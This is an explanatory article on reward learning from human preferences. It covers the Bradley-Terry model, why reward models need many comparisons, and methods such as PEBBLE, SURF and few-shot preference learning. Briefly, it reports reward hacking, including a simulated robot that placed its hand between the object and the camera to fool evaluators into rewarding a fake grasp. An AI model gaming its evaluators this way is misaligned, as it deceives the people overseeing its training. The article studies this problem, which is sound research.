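# Learning reward functions from human preferences: why RLHF needs many queries, and whether reward code written by language models needs fewer

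## What does it mean to learn a reward function from human preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward over time. The rule that produces those numbers is the reward function, which a programmer traditionally writes by hand. It can instead be learned from human preferences. People compare pairs of the agent's behaviours and pick the better one, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict rewards that agree with their picks, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Robotics papers often use an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,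 Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea behind that older name to two independent papers from 2011, and treats the two names as hard to disentangle because their usage overlaps so much.

### A humanoid that should run

Suppose an agent controls a simulated human body and must make it run as fast as possible. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on having a language model write the reward, uses this example. In one public version, the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the agent receives 348 numbers at every step, such as the positions and velocities of the body parts and the forces on them, and outputs 17 torques, one for each hinge in the joints. The policy is the rule that turns the 348 numbers into the 17 torques. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, which people can watch as a video. Here it lasts up to 1,000 steps, or about 15 simulated seconds. The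 return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, though many systems count later rewards slightly less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

The Farama Foundation supplies a hand-written reward with the humanoid body. At every step, the humanoid earns 5 points for keeping its torso between one and two metres off the ground, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts. If the torso leaves that range, the episode ends. Although the task is about speed, this reward can score standing still above running. Before penalties, a humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points. One that runs at 4 metres per second earns 10 points a step, so if it trips after 400 steps, it finishes with 4,000.

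A sparse reward scores only the outcome, such as one point for crossing a finish line and nothing otherwise. It is nearly useless for an untrained policy, because a humanoid that falls over in the first second scores zero however it falls, so training has no differences in score to work with. A dense reward also scores progress towards the outcome, as the Farama terms for posture and speed do. The agent then has something to learn from at every step, but it can also collect points without doing what the designer intended, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

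Even a well-intended dense reward can hinder learning. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) point out that a humanoid rewarded for walking like a human may never discover a faster gait that looks different. The common workaround is to maximise $J + \lambda H$, where $J$ is the task reward and $H$ the dense one, but this requires finding a good $\lambda$. When Lee and colleagues invited non-experts to write dense rewards for simulated robots, the rewards were worse than the experts' versions, and standard training on them often failed.

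Experts mostly seem to design rewards by trial and error too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with the teams behind published self-driving agents. All eight teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had written a weighted sum, then changed the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

The *ground-truth reward* is whichever score the designers of a task take as the correct measure of success, and it may be sparse or dense. Yu and colleagues score their running humanoid by the distance it gains at each step. They class this reward as sparse, although it arrives at every step. It measures only progress, not posture or effort.

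A score with that status can still describe the task poorly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the dense rewards that come with a set of humanoid tasks, including walking and crawling. Of 67 policies trained on those two tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training had just happened to find odd solutions, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the nine trained policies.

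### Judging instead of specifying

Most people could reject the backwards hopper at a glance, even if they couldn't write the formula that excludes it. RLHF relies on people's ability to judge behavior they can't specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do a backflip. The team spent two hours writing a reward function for it, a product of terms for backward rotation, height and so on, and the robot did flip. A second robot learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to give, and its flip was much more elegant.

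Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with a humanoid that was supposed to jump like a person. The obvious measure is height off the ground, but many of their agents did well on it by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other, which isn't a normal jump. A volunteer instead chose a clip in which the humanoid seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the floor and would have scored near the bottom on height.

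Demonstrations also avoid the need to write a reward formula, but they require someone who can perform the task, and few people can show a robot with a very different body how to move. People could also give scores out of ten, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

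Human judgement can also reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object.

### From answers to a reward model

One judgement of which of two trajectories is better is a query. To learn from queries, the reward model needs a link between the numbers it predicts and the choices people make. Nearly all of RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Let $R(\tau)$ be the predicted reward summed over all the steps of trajectory $\tau$. The probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is then

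$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as trajectory 1's sum increasingly exceeds trajectory 2's. Chess rating systems work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

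If the reward model gives one clip of the humanoid a total of 3 and another a total of 2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a person will pick the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, which is why comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) stresses. Doubling the original totals to 6 and 4 does change the prediction, to 0.88.

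Training then makes the people's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\right]$$

where the sum runs over all answered queries. If the person chose trajectory 1, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0; for a tie, both are one half. In the example, a person who picks the first clip adds $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss. A person who picks the second adds 1.31. The correction to the network grows with the surprise. After the expected answer, the push to widen the gap between the totals has strength 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while the unexpected answer pushes them the other way with strength 0.73.

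People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better, but the plain formula gives this almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95.

### The loop

Fitting the reward model once is not enough. The first videos of the humanoid show a body collapsing in various ways, and answers about those can teach the reward model that upright is better than flat, but hardly anything about running. The method of Christiano and colleagues therefore keeps asking while the agent learns:

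1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts out clips of one to two seconds and selects pairs to show. It keeps several reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and prefers the pairs on which they disagree most.
3. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
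4. The reward models train on all the answers so far (for the Atari games, on the latest 3,000).
5. The policy trains to earn more of the newly predicted reward, its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies the next clips.

In practice these steps run at the same time, so the agent never waits for the person. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the questions came at the start, when the policy moved at random. Questions then became less frequent as training went on.

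When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning and asked no later questions, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early answers had captured part of the goal, but the policy then moved into situations they did not cover.

RLHF with deep neural networks began with their 2017 experiments. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human queries brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the real reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 queries each, with more mixed results: the agent surpassed the standard algorithm at Enduro, a driving game, but never got past the first level of Qbert. The results with human feedback come from a single run per task. A typical answer took three to five seconds, so a whole task needed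 between half an hour and five hours of someone's time. The researchers estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour and $25 in computing, and concluded that reducing the number of human answers further was already bringing diminishing returns. Later researchers disagreed, partly because harder tasks turned out to need far more comparisons.

Researchers extended the scheme to language models by treating a prompt as the state and the reply as the behaviour to compare. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that summarisation took 60,000 human labels. Liu and colleagues describe what became the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to people's choices between replies, and finally train the language model on that reward with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

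### Preferences without people

Many experiments on learning from human preferences use a program instead of a person to answer the queries. The program adds up a ground-truth reward over each of the two trajectories and picks the one with the higher total. The agent receives only these choices, not the rewards.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, gives two reasons for simulating human preferences. Real people answer too slowly when a researcher wants to test many algorithms, and researchers can't look up a person's reward function to check how well the agent has satisfied it. Simulated answers come immediately from a known reward function, which researchers can also use to score the finished policy.

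The simulated judge is also more precise than a person. If one clip shows the humanoid covering 6 metres and the other 5.9, it picks the first every time, where a person would probably call them equal. It can also take account of things that a video doesn't show, such as torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their robot tasks. When they compared the two kinds of judge on these tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn.

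To narrow the gap, *B-Pref* adds human failings to the perfect judge one at a time. One version reverses a tenth of the judge's answers. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip. A third chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it prefers a clip with a total reward of 3 to one with a total of 2 only 73% of the time. The two algorithms Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with correct answers but often badly with the reversed or random ones.

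Simulated preferences with this kind of noise are still based on the ground truth, and for humanoids that may be the larger problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the official score on a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 on the humanoid ones. The study was small, with two raters, but walking speed is hard to judge by eye when the gait is messy, while a simulated judge uses the exact value.

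## Why does a learned reward model need so many comparisons?

How many comparisons a reward model needs depends heavily on the task. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues set limits of 500 to 2,000 queries for teaching simulated robots to walk, but 10,000 or 20,000 for teaching a robot arm to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) write in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that a neural reward model usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of queries. They cite 25,000 for opening a drawer and up to 50,000 for some other robot-arm tasks. A program answered the queries in these experiments. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to answer 10,000 queries and at least 42 hours to answer 50,000.

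Lee and colleagues set maximum budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 labels for their robot-arm tasks, but didn't look for the smallest number that would work. They don't report that the button-press task needs more than 10,000 labels, although it has a reputation for needing that many.

A learned reward model needs many comparisons partly because of limits inherent in comparisons, which no algorithm can remove. The rest of the need comes from the network's lack of prior information and from how clips are chosen for comparison, and better algorithms can reduce this part.

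### At most one bit

A choice between two clips has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries the full bit only if the reward model had no idea which clip would win and the person never errs. If the person picks the wrong clip with probability $p$, an answer is worth at most

$$1 - H(p), \quad \text{where } H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

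An answer gives 0.53 bits of information if one answer in ten is wrong, and 0.19 bits if one in four is. Christiano and colleagues assumed fewer errors. They assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, and half of those random answers are right by luck, which leaves 0.71 bits. Close calls give even less information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person prefers a clip worth 3 points to one worth 2 only 73% of the time, so the answer gives just 0.16 bits about which clip is better. Easy questions don't help much either. If the reward model correctly gives one clip a 95% chance of winning, even a perfectly reliable answer adds only 0.29 bits on average.

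Each answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand error-free answers carry at most 125 bytes of information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the humanoid receives a thousand rewards in one full-length episode.

Still, twenty correct one-bit answers can pick one reward function out of a million if each answer halves the list of candidates. With a tenth of the answers wrong, the minimum rises to about 38, and with a quarter wrong, to about 106. Both are far below 10,000. The walking robots and the robot arm in *B-Pref* also learned from the same kind of answer, yet their budgets differ by a factor of at least five. The one-bit limit contributes, but most of the comparisons must be needed because a neural network can represent so many candidate rewards and a question so rarely halves them.

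### One answer for fifty steps

Clips in *B-Pref* last 50 steps for the walking robots and 25 for the arm, and each answer applies to whole clips. Suppose a humanoid runs well for 40 steps and then stumbles for 10, and a person prefers another clip in which it walks slowly but steadily. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the total predicted reward of each clip, so it doesn't identify which steps led to the preference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The loss pushes up the predicted reward of all 50 steps in the preferred clip and pushes down all 50 in the other with equal strength, including the 40 good ones. Only further comparisons can correct this, because good strides appear in preferred clips more often than stumbles do.

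*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) presents a method designed for small numbers of labels, but lists as a limitation that preferences between trajectories can't accurately separate good from bad actions within one trajectory. Human habits, such as favouring the end of a clip, could make this worse. The *B-Pref* judge with that habit gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. The last ten steps of a 50-step clip therefore get about two thirds of the weight, but the reward model still spreads the answer over all 50.

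Shorter clips would make it easier to tell which moments led to a preference, but they also give the person comparing them less to judge by. A single frame of a humanoid with one foot in the air could show a stride or the start of a fall.

A score out of ten for the whole clip would have the same flaw, so the problem isn't specific to comparisons. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that are told only the total reward of a trajectory, and treats a comparison between two trajectories as a weaker version of that signal. It still proves the same theoretical guarantee for both on how much experience the agent needs.

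### Different rewards, same answers

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so many reward functions fit any set of answers equally well. This is sometimes harmless, but it can reverse the behaviour. Suppose the true reward for the humanoid is 1.25 times its speed, so running at 4 metres per second earns 5 points a step. Subtracting 6 points from every step changes that to −1. If two clips have the same length, the difference between their totals stays the same, and so does every predicted answer. Lee and colleagues compare only clips of equal length, so their queries couldn't distinguish the two rewards.

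But the humanoid's episode ends when it falls. Under the first reward, running for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points. Under the second, it earns −1,000, while falling over where it stands within 20 steps earns −120. An agent trained on the second reward would therefore do best to fall immediately. More comparisons of the same kind can't rule out the second reward. The designer has to fix the level of the reward by some convention, as Liu and colleagues advise, or use episodes of fixed length, where adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy.

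Answers from a judge who never errs also don't determine the reward's scale. If a person picks the first clip every time, reward totals of 6 and 4 for the two clips fit the answers better than 3 and 2, and 60 and 40 fit better still. Lee and colleagues deal with this by limiting the network's output to between −1 and 1. The rewards it learned from a perfect judge then rose and fell roughly with the ground truth, though on a different scale.

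Other ambiguities come from the choice of clips. If the humanoid leans forward whenever it runs fast, a reward for leaning explains the answers as well as a reward for speed. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the compared pairs leave out a difference that matters to the decision, there are two possible rewards for which no algorithm can decide correctly in both cases, however many answers it has. A better choice of clips does help with this kind of ambiguity, because one clip of a humanoid leaning without moving would separate the two explanations.

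Losing the absolute level can even help, because taking the difference between two options in the same context cancels anything the context adds to both, such as an easy prompt that raises the score of every reply. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting these differences with fitting each reward directly when numerical rewards are available. For linear rewards, neither approach is always better, because taking differences removes the bias from context but can make the estimates noisier. The paper also cites a test by Christiano and colleagues on Atari games, in which neither comparisons nor the actual returns were consistently the better training signal. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the use of comparisons is the main reason a reward model needs so many queries.

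### Which of the 348 numbers matter?

Anyone who watches the humanoid knows that its speed and posture matter, but a new reward model receives 348 unlabelled numbers. It must learn from the comparisons alone that one of these numbers is forward speed and that most of the others are irrelevant.

Two experiments suggest that this takes a large share of the queries. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had a network learn how states and actions lead to later states, which requires no human answers, and built the reward model on what it had learned. This improved sample efficiency by an order of magnitude, with the largest gains on harder tasks and when answers were few or noisy. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten earlier robot-arm tasks, after which a twentieth of the usual feedback was enough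 on every new task except Button Press.

The price of not knowing the right weights also has a formula, at least for simple rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$r(s,a) = \theta^{*} \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of feature values, such as speed and height, and $\theta^{*}$ is the list of true weights, which the model has to infer from the answers. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that make $n$ answers most probable. If the compared pairs cover every relevant direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

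$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^{*}\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^{2}\, n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-LB} + e^{LB}}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference between two options, taken over the pairs that people compared. The matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$ does the averaging, where $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two options in comparison $i$. $L$ is the maximum length of the feature vector and $B$ is the maximum length of the weight vector, so no single reward exceeds $LB$ in size. The paper doesn't specify the constant $C$, so the formula can show how $n$ grows but not how many comparisons a task needs.

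For a fixed error, $n$ grows in proportion to $d + \log(1/\delta)$, and halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 3. The Farama Foundation's hand-written humanoid reward has four terms, so a model that used those terms and had to learn only their weights would have $d = 4$ and a sum of 7. A model with a separate weight for each of the 348 observed numbers would have a sum of 351 and need about 50 times as many comparisons. Language models have longer feature vectors. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, which would require nearly 600 times as many comparisons as the four-term model.

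The range of the reward has a larger effect, through $\gamma$. If two options differ in reward by $LB$ and a person picks the better one with probability $q$, then $\gamma = q(1-q)$.

| $LB$ | $q$ | $\gamma$ | Comparisons needed, relative to $LB = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 875 |

When one option is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so the answers hardly show whether the gap is 4 points or 6. (The bound for rankings, which includes pairs as a special case, has $2LB$ in place of $LB$ and grows even faster.) When people compare whole trajectories, the model adds up the features over all steps, so longer clips can widen the range further.

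This matters less for choosing between options, because an agent seldom needs to know whether the gap is 4 or 6. It needs to know which option is better, and a large gap makes that easy. Chen and Tan analyse the reward that an agent loses by choosing the wrong option. In a setting with finitely many states and actions, they show that this loss can shrink roughly as $e^{-n/H}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $H$ measures how hard the problem is, which depends on how close the other options come to the best one. They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. When the loss shrinks exponentially, cutting it to a tenth takes a fixed number of extra comparisons, whereas it would take a hundred times as many comparisons if the loss shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

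Both results assume that the features are known, that the reward is linear in them and that people choose with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A neural reward model also has to learn the features, which may take the most comparisons, and the formulas don't account for this. The number of weights in a network is also the wrong value to use for $d$, since the reward networks in *B-Pref* have more than 100,000 weights each, yet the walking robots learned from at most 2,000 answers.

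### Ranking more than two clips

A person who has watched four clips can give more information by ranking them all than by judging them in two pairs. Two pairwise judgments give at most 2 bits, while a full ranking of the four has 24 possible outcomes and gives up to 4.6 bits. Ranking nine clips gives up to 18.5 bits. Naming only the best and worst of six clips allows 30 different answers and gives up to 4.9 bits.

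Zhu and colleagues learn from rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. It treats a ranking of $K$ options as a series of choices. The person first picks the best, with each option's chance proportional to $e$ raised to its reward, then picks the best of those left, until every option is ranked. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI instead split each ranking into all its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, treated as separate comparisons. Both approaches converge on the right weights, but the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. If A beats B and B beats C, it follows that A beats C. With enough data, the model of the whole ranking is therefore more accurate. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with rankings of four and nine options, and the advantage was larger with nine.

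They don't prove that a ranking of $K$ clips replaces any particular number of pairwise comparisons. Their bound for whole rankings gets worse as $K$ grows, which they attribute to a loose analysis. They also cite advice to rank no more than seven options at once, because people can keep only so much in mind.

### Asking about the wrong behaviour

All these calculations take the compared clips as given. But the clips come from the policy, and at first nearly all of them are bad. Lee and colleagues point out that a random policy visits few kinds of state and does nothing coherent, so the questions are similar and the answers provide little information. Some tasks also have stages that must be learned in order. As Hejna and Sadigh note, people can't use comparisons to show where a robot should put a block until it has learned to pick one up.

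The perfect simulated judge has to pick a winner even when the robot collapses in both clips. *B-Pref* also includes two more sensible judges, which use a threshold equal to a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. One skips the question if neither clip's total reward reaches the threshold, and the other declares a tie if the totals differ by less than the threshold. On the four-legged robot, a hard task, both were more useful than the judge that always named the true winner. The forced choice is correct, but it pushes the predicted totals apart even when the true totals are nearly equal.

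Better algorithms can improve the early clips. PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms in the benchmark, has the robot explore as many different states as it can before the first question. With that exploration in place, Lee and colleagues varied the timing of the questions, starting with half or twice as many while keeping the total the same, and saw no big gain on most tasks.

The policy later reaches states that no query has covered, as the Pong agent that rallied forever did, and a high predicted reward there may be an error. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which an agent that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons it has. A cautious agent, which rates each action by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, has a loss that shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The penalty that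 keeps language models close to their starting point during RLHF has a similar effect.

A cautious agent stays near what it knows, though, and a humanoid that has only ever walked needs new comparisons before it can run. Choosing those comparisons is difficult. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that asking about pairs where the reward model was least certain worked better than asking at random, even though more of the answers were ties. Choosing pairs for variety did no better than random choice. Hejna and Sadigh are more sceptical, and say that, at least for simpler reward models, methods for choosing questions have not been much more efficient in practice than random selection. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a newer method that also relies on uncertainty, still describes efficient use of human feedback as a challenge.

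A learned reward model may need so many comparisons partly because most methods pick the ones that should improve the model most overall. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this doesn't necessarily improve the agent's performance. For example, a humanoid that can already run gains nothing from a reward model that scores its earlier falls more accurately.

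## How far can the number of comparisons fall while the reward stays a neural network?

On simulated robot tasks, researchers have cut the number of comparisons from thousands to hundreds, and for a few simple tasks a person has taught a robot with 100 answers or fewer. For language models, the largest measured reduction is about tenfold. Much of the reduction comes from using other resources, such as experience the agent gathers on its own, data from earlier tasks or extra computing.

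### Asking better questions

Ideally, the system would ask the question that would most improve the agent's behaviour, but finding it would mean predicting what the agent would learn from each possible answer, which takes far too much computation. Most systems therefore ask about pairs of clips that the reward model is unsure how to rank. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling, which picks the pairs on which several reward models differ most. Entropy sampling picks the pairs in which the first clip's predicted chance of winning is closest to 50%. If three models give the first clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, both methods would pick that pair. If all three give it 50%, only entropy sampling would, and it may keep picking the same pair even when the two clips really are equally good.

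*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) found that both methods beat random choice on the four-legged robot but not on two simpler walking and running robots. They also made little difference on the easiest robot-arm tasks.

A person may not be able to answer the questions these methods pick. When Hejna and Sadigh replaced the simulated judge with a person, the two clips in the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical, because they differed only slightly in the robot's joint positions. The researchers let people skip such pairs and, on the robot-arm tasks, chose the first half of the questions at random. Experiments with a simulated judge can make these near-ties look more useful than they are.

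Newer robotics methods try to avoid questions that nobody can answer. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with clearly different motion, and *DAPPER* (2025) models how well people can tell two clips apart. *SPEAR* (2026), which gets its answers from an AI model, predicts how likely a question is to get an answer and weights the question's expected information by that probability. For example, a question that would yield 0.8 bits but gets an answer only a quarter of the time yields 0.2 bits on average, half as much as a 0.4-bit question that always gets an answer.

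### Exploring first and updating old rewards

PEBBLE improves the first clips by having the robot explore before the first question. For 10,000 steps, the robot earns the reward

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $s_t^{k}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. A robot that keeps lying in the same position earns little, while one that tries a new posture earns more.

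PEBBLE's other main change is to keep the agent's old experience and recalculate all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Some reinforcement learning algorithms store past experience and train on it many times, so they learn much faster. But each stored step comes with a reward, which goes out of date when new answers change the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had therefore used algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, so the agent needed more practice and the person had to supervise it for longer. Because PEBBLE updates the stored rewards, an answer given late in training can change what the agent learns from a fall it recorded at the start.

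With 1,400 simulated answers, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same algorithm trained on the real reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse than its own algorithm trained on the real reward, even with 2,100 answers. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further.

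Robot arms were harder, and Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 2,500 and 10,000 answers even for the easier tasks, such as opening a window. Hejna and Sadigh later found that exploration didn't help much on such tasks. A legged robot soon reaches many of the states that matter, but an arm has to reach a particular object and then do something with it.

The PEBBLE team also answered questions themselves. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with about 900 in OpenAI's earlier demonstration, although nobody scored the two flips on a common scale. Another simulated robot, which had earned the maximum official score by walking on one leg, walked on both legs after 200 human answers.

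### Getting more training from each answer

A robot produces far more experience than a person can judge. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label some of the rest. If the model predicts with at least 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks) which of two unjudged clips a person would prefer, it trains on that prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if a person had given it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, confidence of at least 99% means that the clips' predicted total rewards differ by at least 4.6.

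Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the person wants, and even a person's answer to such a question would carry only about 0.08 bits. They help by training the reward model to make confident predictions across the robot's wider experience, where a handful of answers would otherwise leave it uncertain. But the model can also train on its own mistakes, and performance fell on a walking task when the confidence threshold was only 95%.

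SURF also makes extra training examples from each answered question by cropping the clips. It cuts both 60-step clips to the same random length of 45 to 55 steps and assumes that the person's preference still holds. The two cuts can start at different steps, so one answer can produce roughly 1,400 different pairs. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, for example if the cut removes a stumble in the robot's last five steps. Still, cropping on its own improved the results, while adding noise to the recorded states made them worse.

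On the window-opening task, SURF needed 400 answers to match training on the real reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF helped most when only 50 or 100 answers were available. Harder tasks, such as hammering a nail, still had a budget of 10,000 answers. A program gave all the answers.

### Starting from earlier tasks

To pre-train their reward model on ten earlier robot-arm tasks, Hejna and Sadigh used model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task:

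$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the network's weights, $D_i$ for the answers from earlier task $i$, $L$ for the loss on those answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the sizes of the training steps. The inner expression gives the weights after one training step on task $i$. MAML then changes the starting weights to make the loss *after* that step as low as possible. On a new task, the system returns to these starting weights each time new answers arrive and adapts them to all the answers so far.

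Pre-training on earlier tasks cut the number of answers needed for each new task to between 200 and 2,500. But the pre-training used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of every earlier task, for a total of 1.5 million. A program generated these comparisons from ground-truth rewards that experts had already written. This approach may suit someone who wants to teach the same arm many related skills, but it's of little use for the first task on a new robot. Hejna and Sadigh also expect training from scratch to work better if a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

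Because the method needed so few answers, the researchers could test it with people. One expert user taught a simulated arm to close a window by giving 64 answers, which took about 45 minutes with four policies training in parallel. PEBBLE failed completely with the same number of answers, but made some progress at closing a door with 100. Pre-training may have been a handicap on the door task, because the arm can close the door by slamming into it, while the pre-trained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. On a simpler reaching task, four people gave 48 answers each, and the method's performance began to decline when fewer than three quarters of a person's answers agreed with the ground truth.

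The table shows the query budgets in these experiments. The researchers set most of them in advance, so smaller budgets might have worked. When Hejna and Sadigh halved theirs, the results hardly changed on three of the six robot-arm tasks.

| Method | Walking and running, simulated answers | Robot arms, simulated answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (2021) | 400–1,400 | 2,500–50,000 | 50–200 |
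| SURF (2022) | 100–1,000 | 400–10,000 | Not tested |
| Few-shot preference learning (2022) | 200–1,000 | 200–2,500 | 36–100 |

A newer approach starts from a simple heuristic reward instead of data from other tasks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the neural network learns only a correction to that heuristic. Five volunteers answered questions about the window-opening task, with a budget of 400 questions, or about half an hour at the usual speed. The method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the screen also showed each clip's cumulative reward, so the volunteers weren't judging from the videos alone.

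### Ten times fewer labels for a language model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind attack the same problem for language models. Their baseline, offline RLHF, is the standard recipe, with all the labels (one choice between two replies each) collected on the starting model's replies. The new algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model as the labels arrive:

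1. The language model writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system picks the two replies whose comparison is most in dispute among 100 versions of the reward model.
3. A simulated judge chooses between the two, and the reward model trains on the 64 choices.
4. The language model trains on the updated rewards and writes replies to the next prompts.

The 100 versions share one large network and differ only in small networks on top, which add less than 5% to its size. Each version includes a fixed random network and another trained on the choices. Where there is plenty of data, the trained network can learn to compensate for the random one, so the versions tend to agree. Where data is scarce, the random networks still affect the output, and the versions disagree. In one example, where the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the system scored comparing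 "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." as least informative and comparing "positive" with "Neutral." as most informative.

Step 4 needed a fix, because earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. For a reply $Y$ compared with another reply $Y'$, the main part of the update to the language model is

$$\left(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \ln \pi(Y)$$

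where $p$ is the predicted chance that $Y$ wins, $\pi(Y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $Y$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. The algorithm applies this to both replies. If the better one has a 73% chance of winning, then without $\epsilon$ the two replies get signals of +0.23 and −0.23. With an $\epsilon$ of, say, 0.05, they get +0.28 and −0.18, so the model learns a little more from what to write than from what to avoid. With the nudge, training no longer collapsed.

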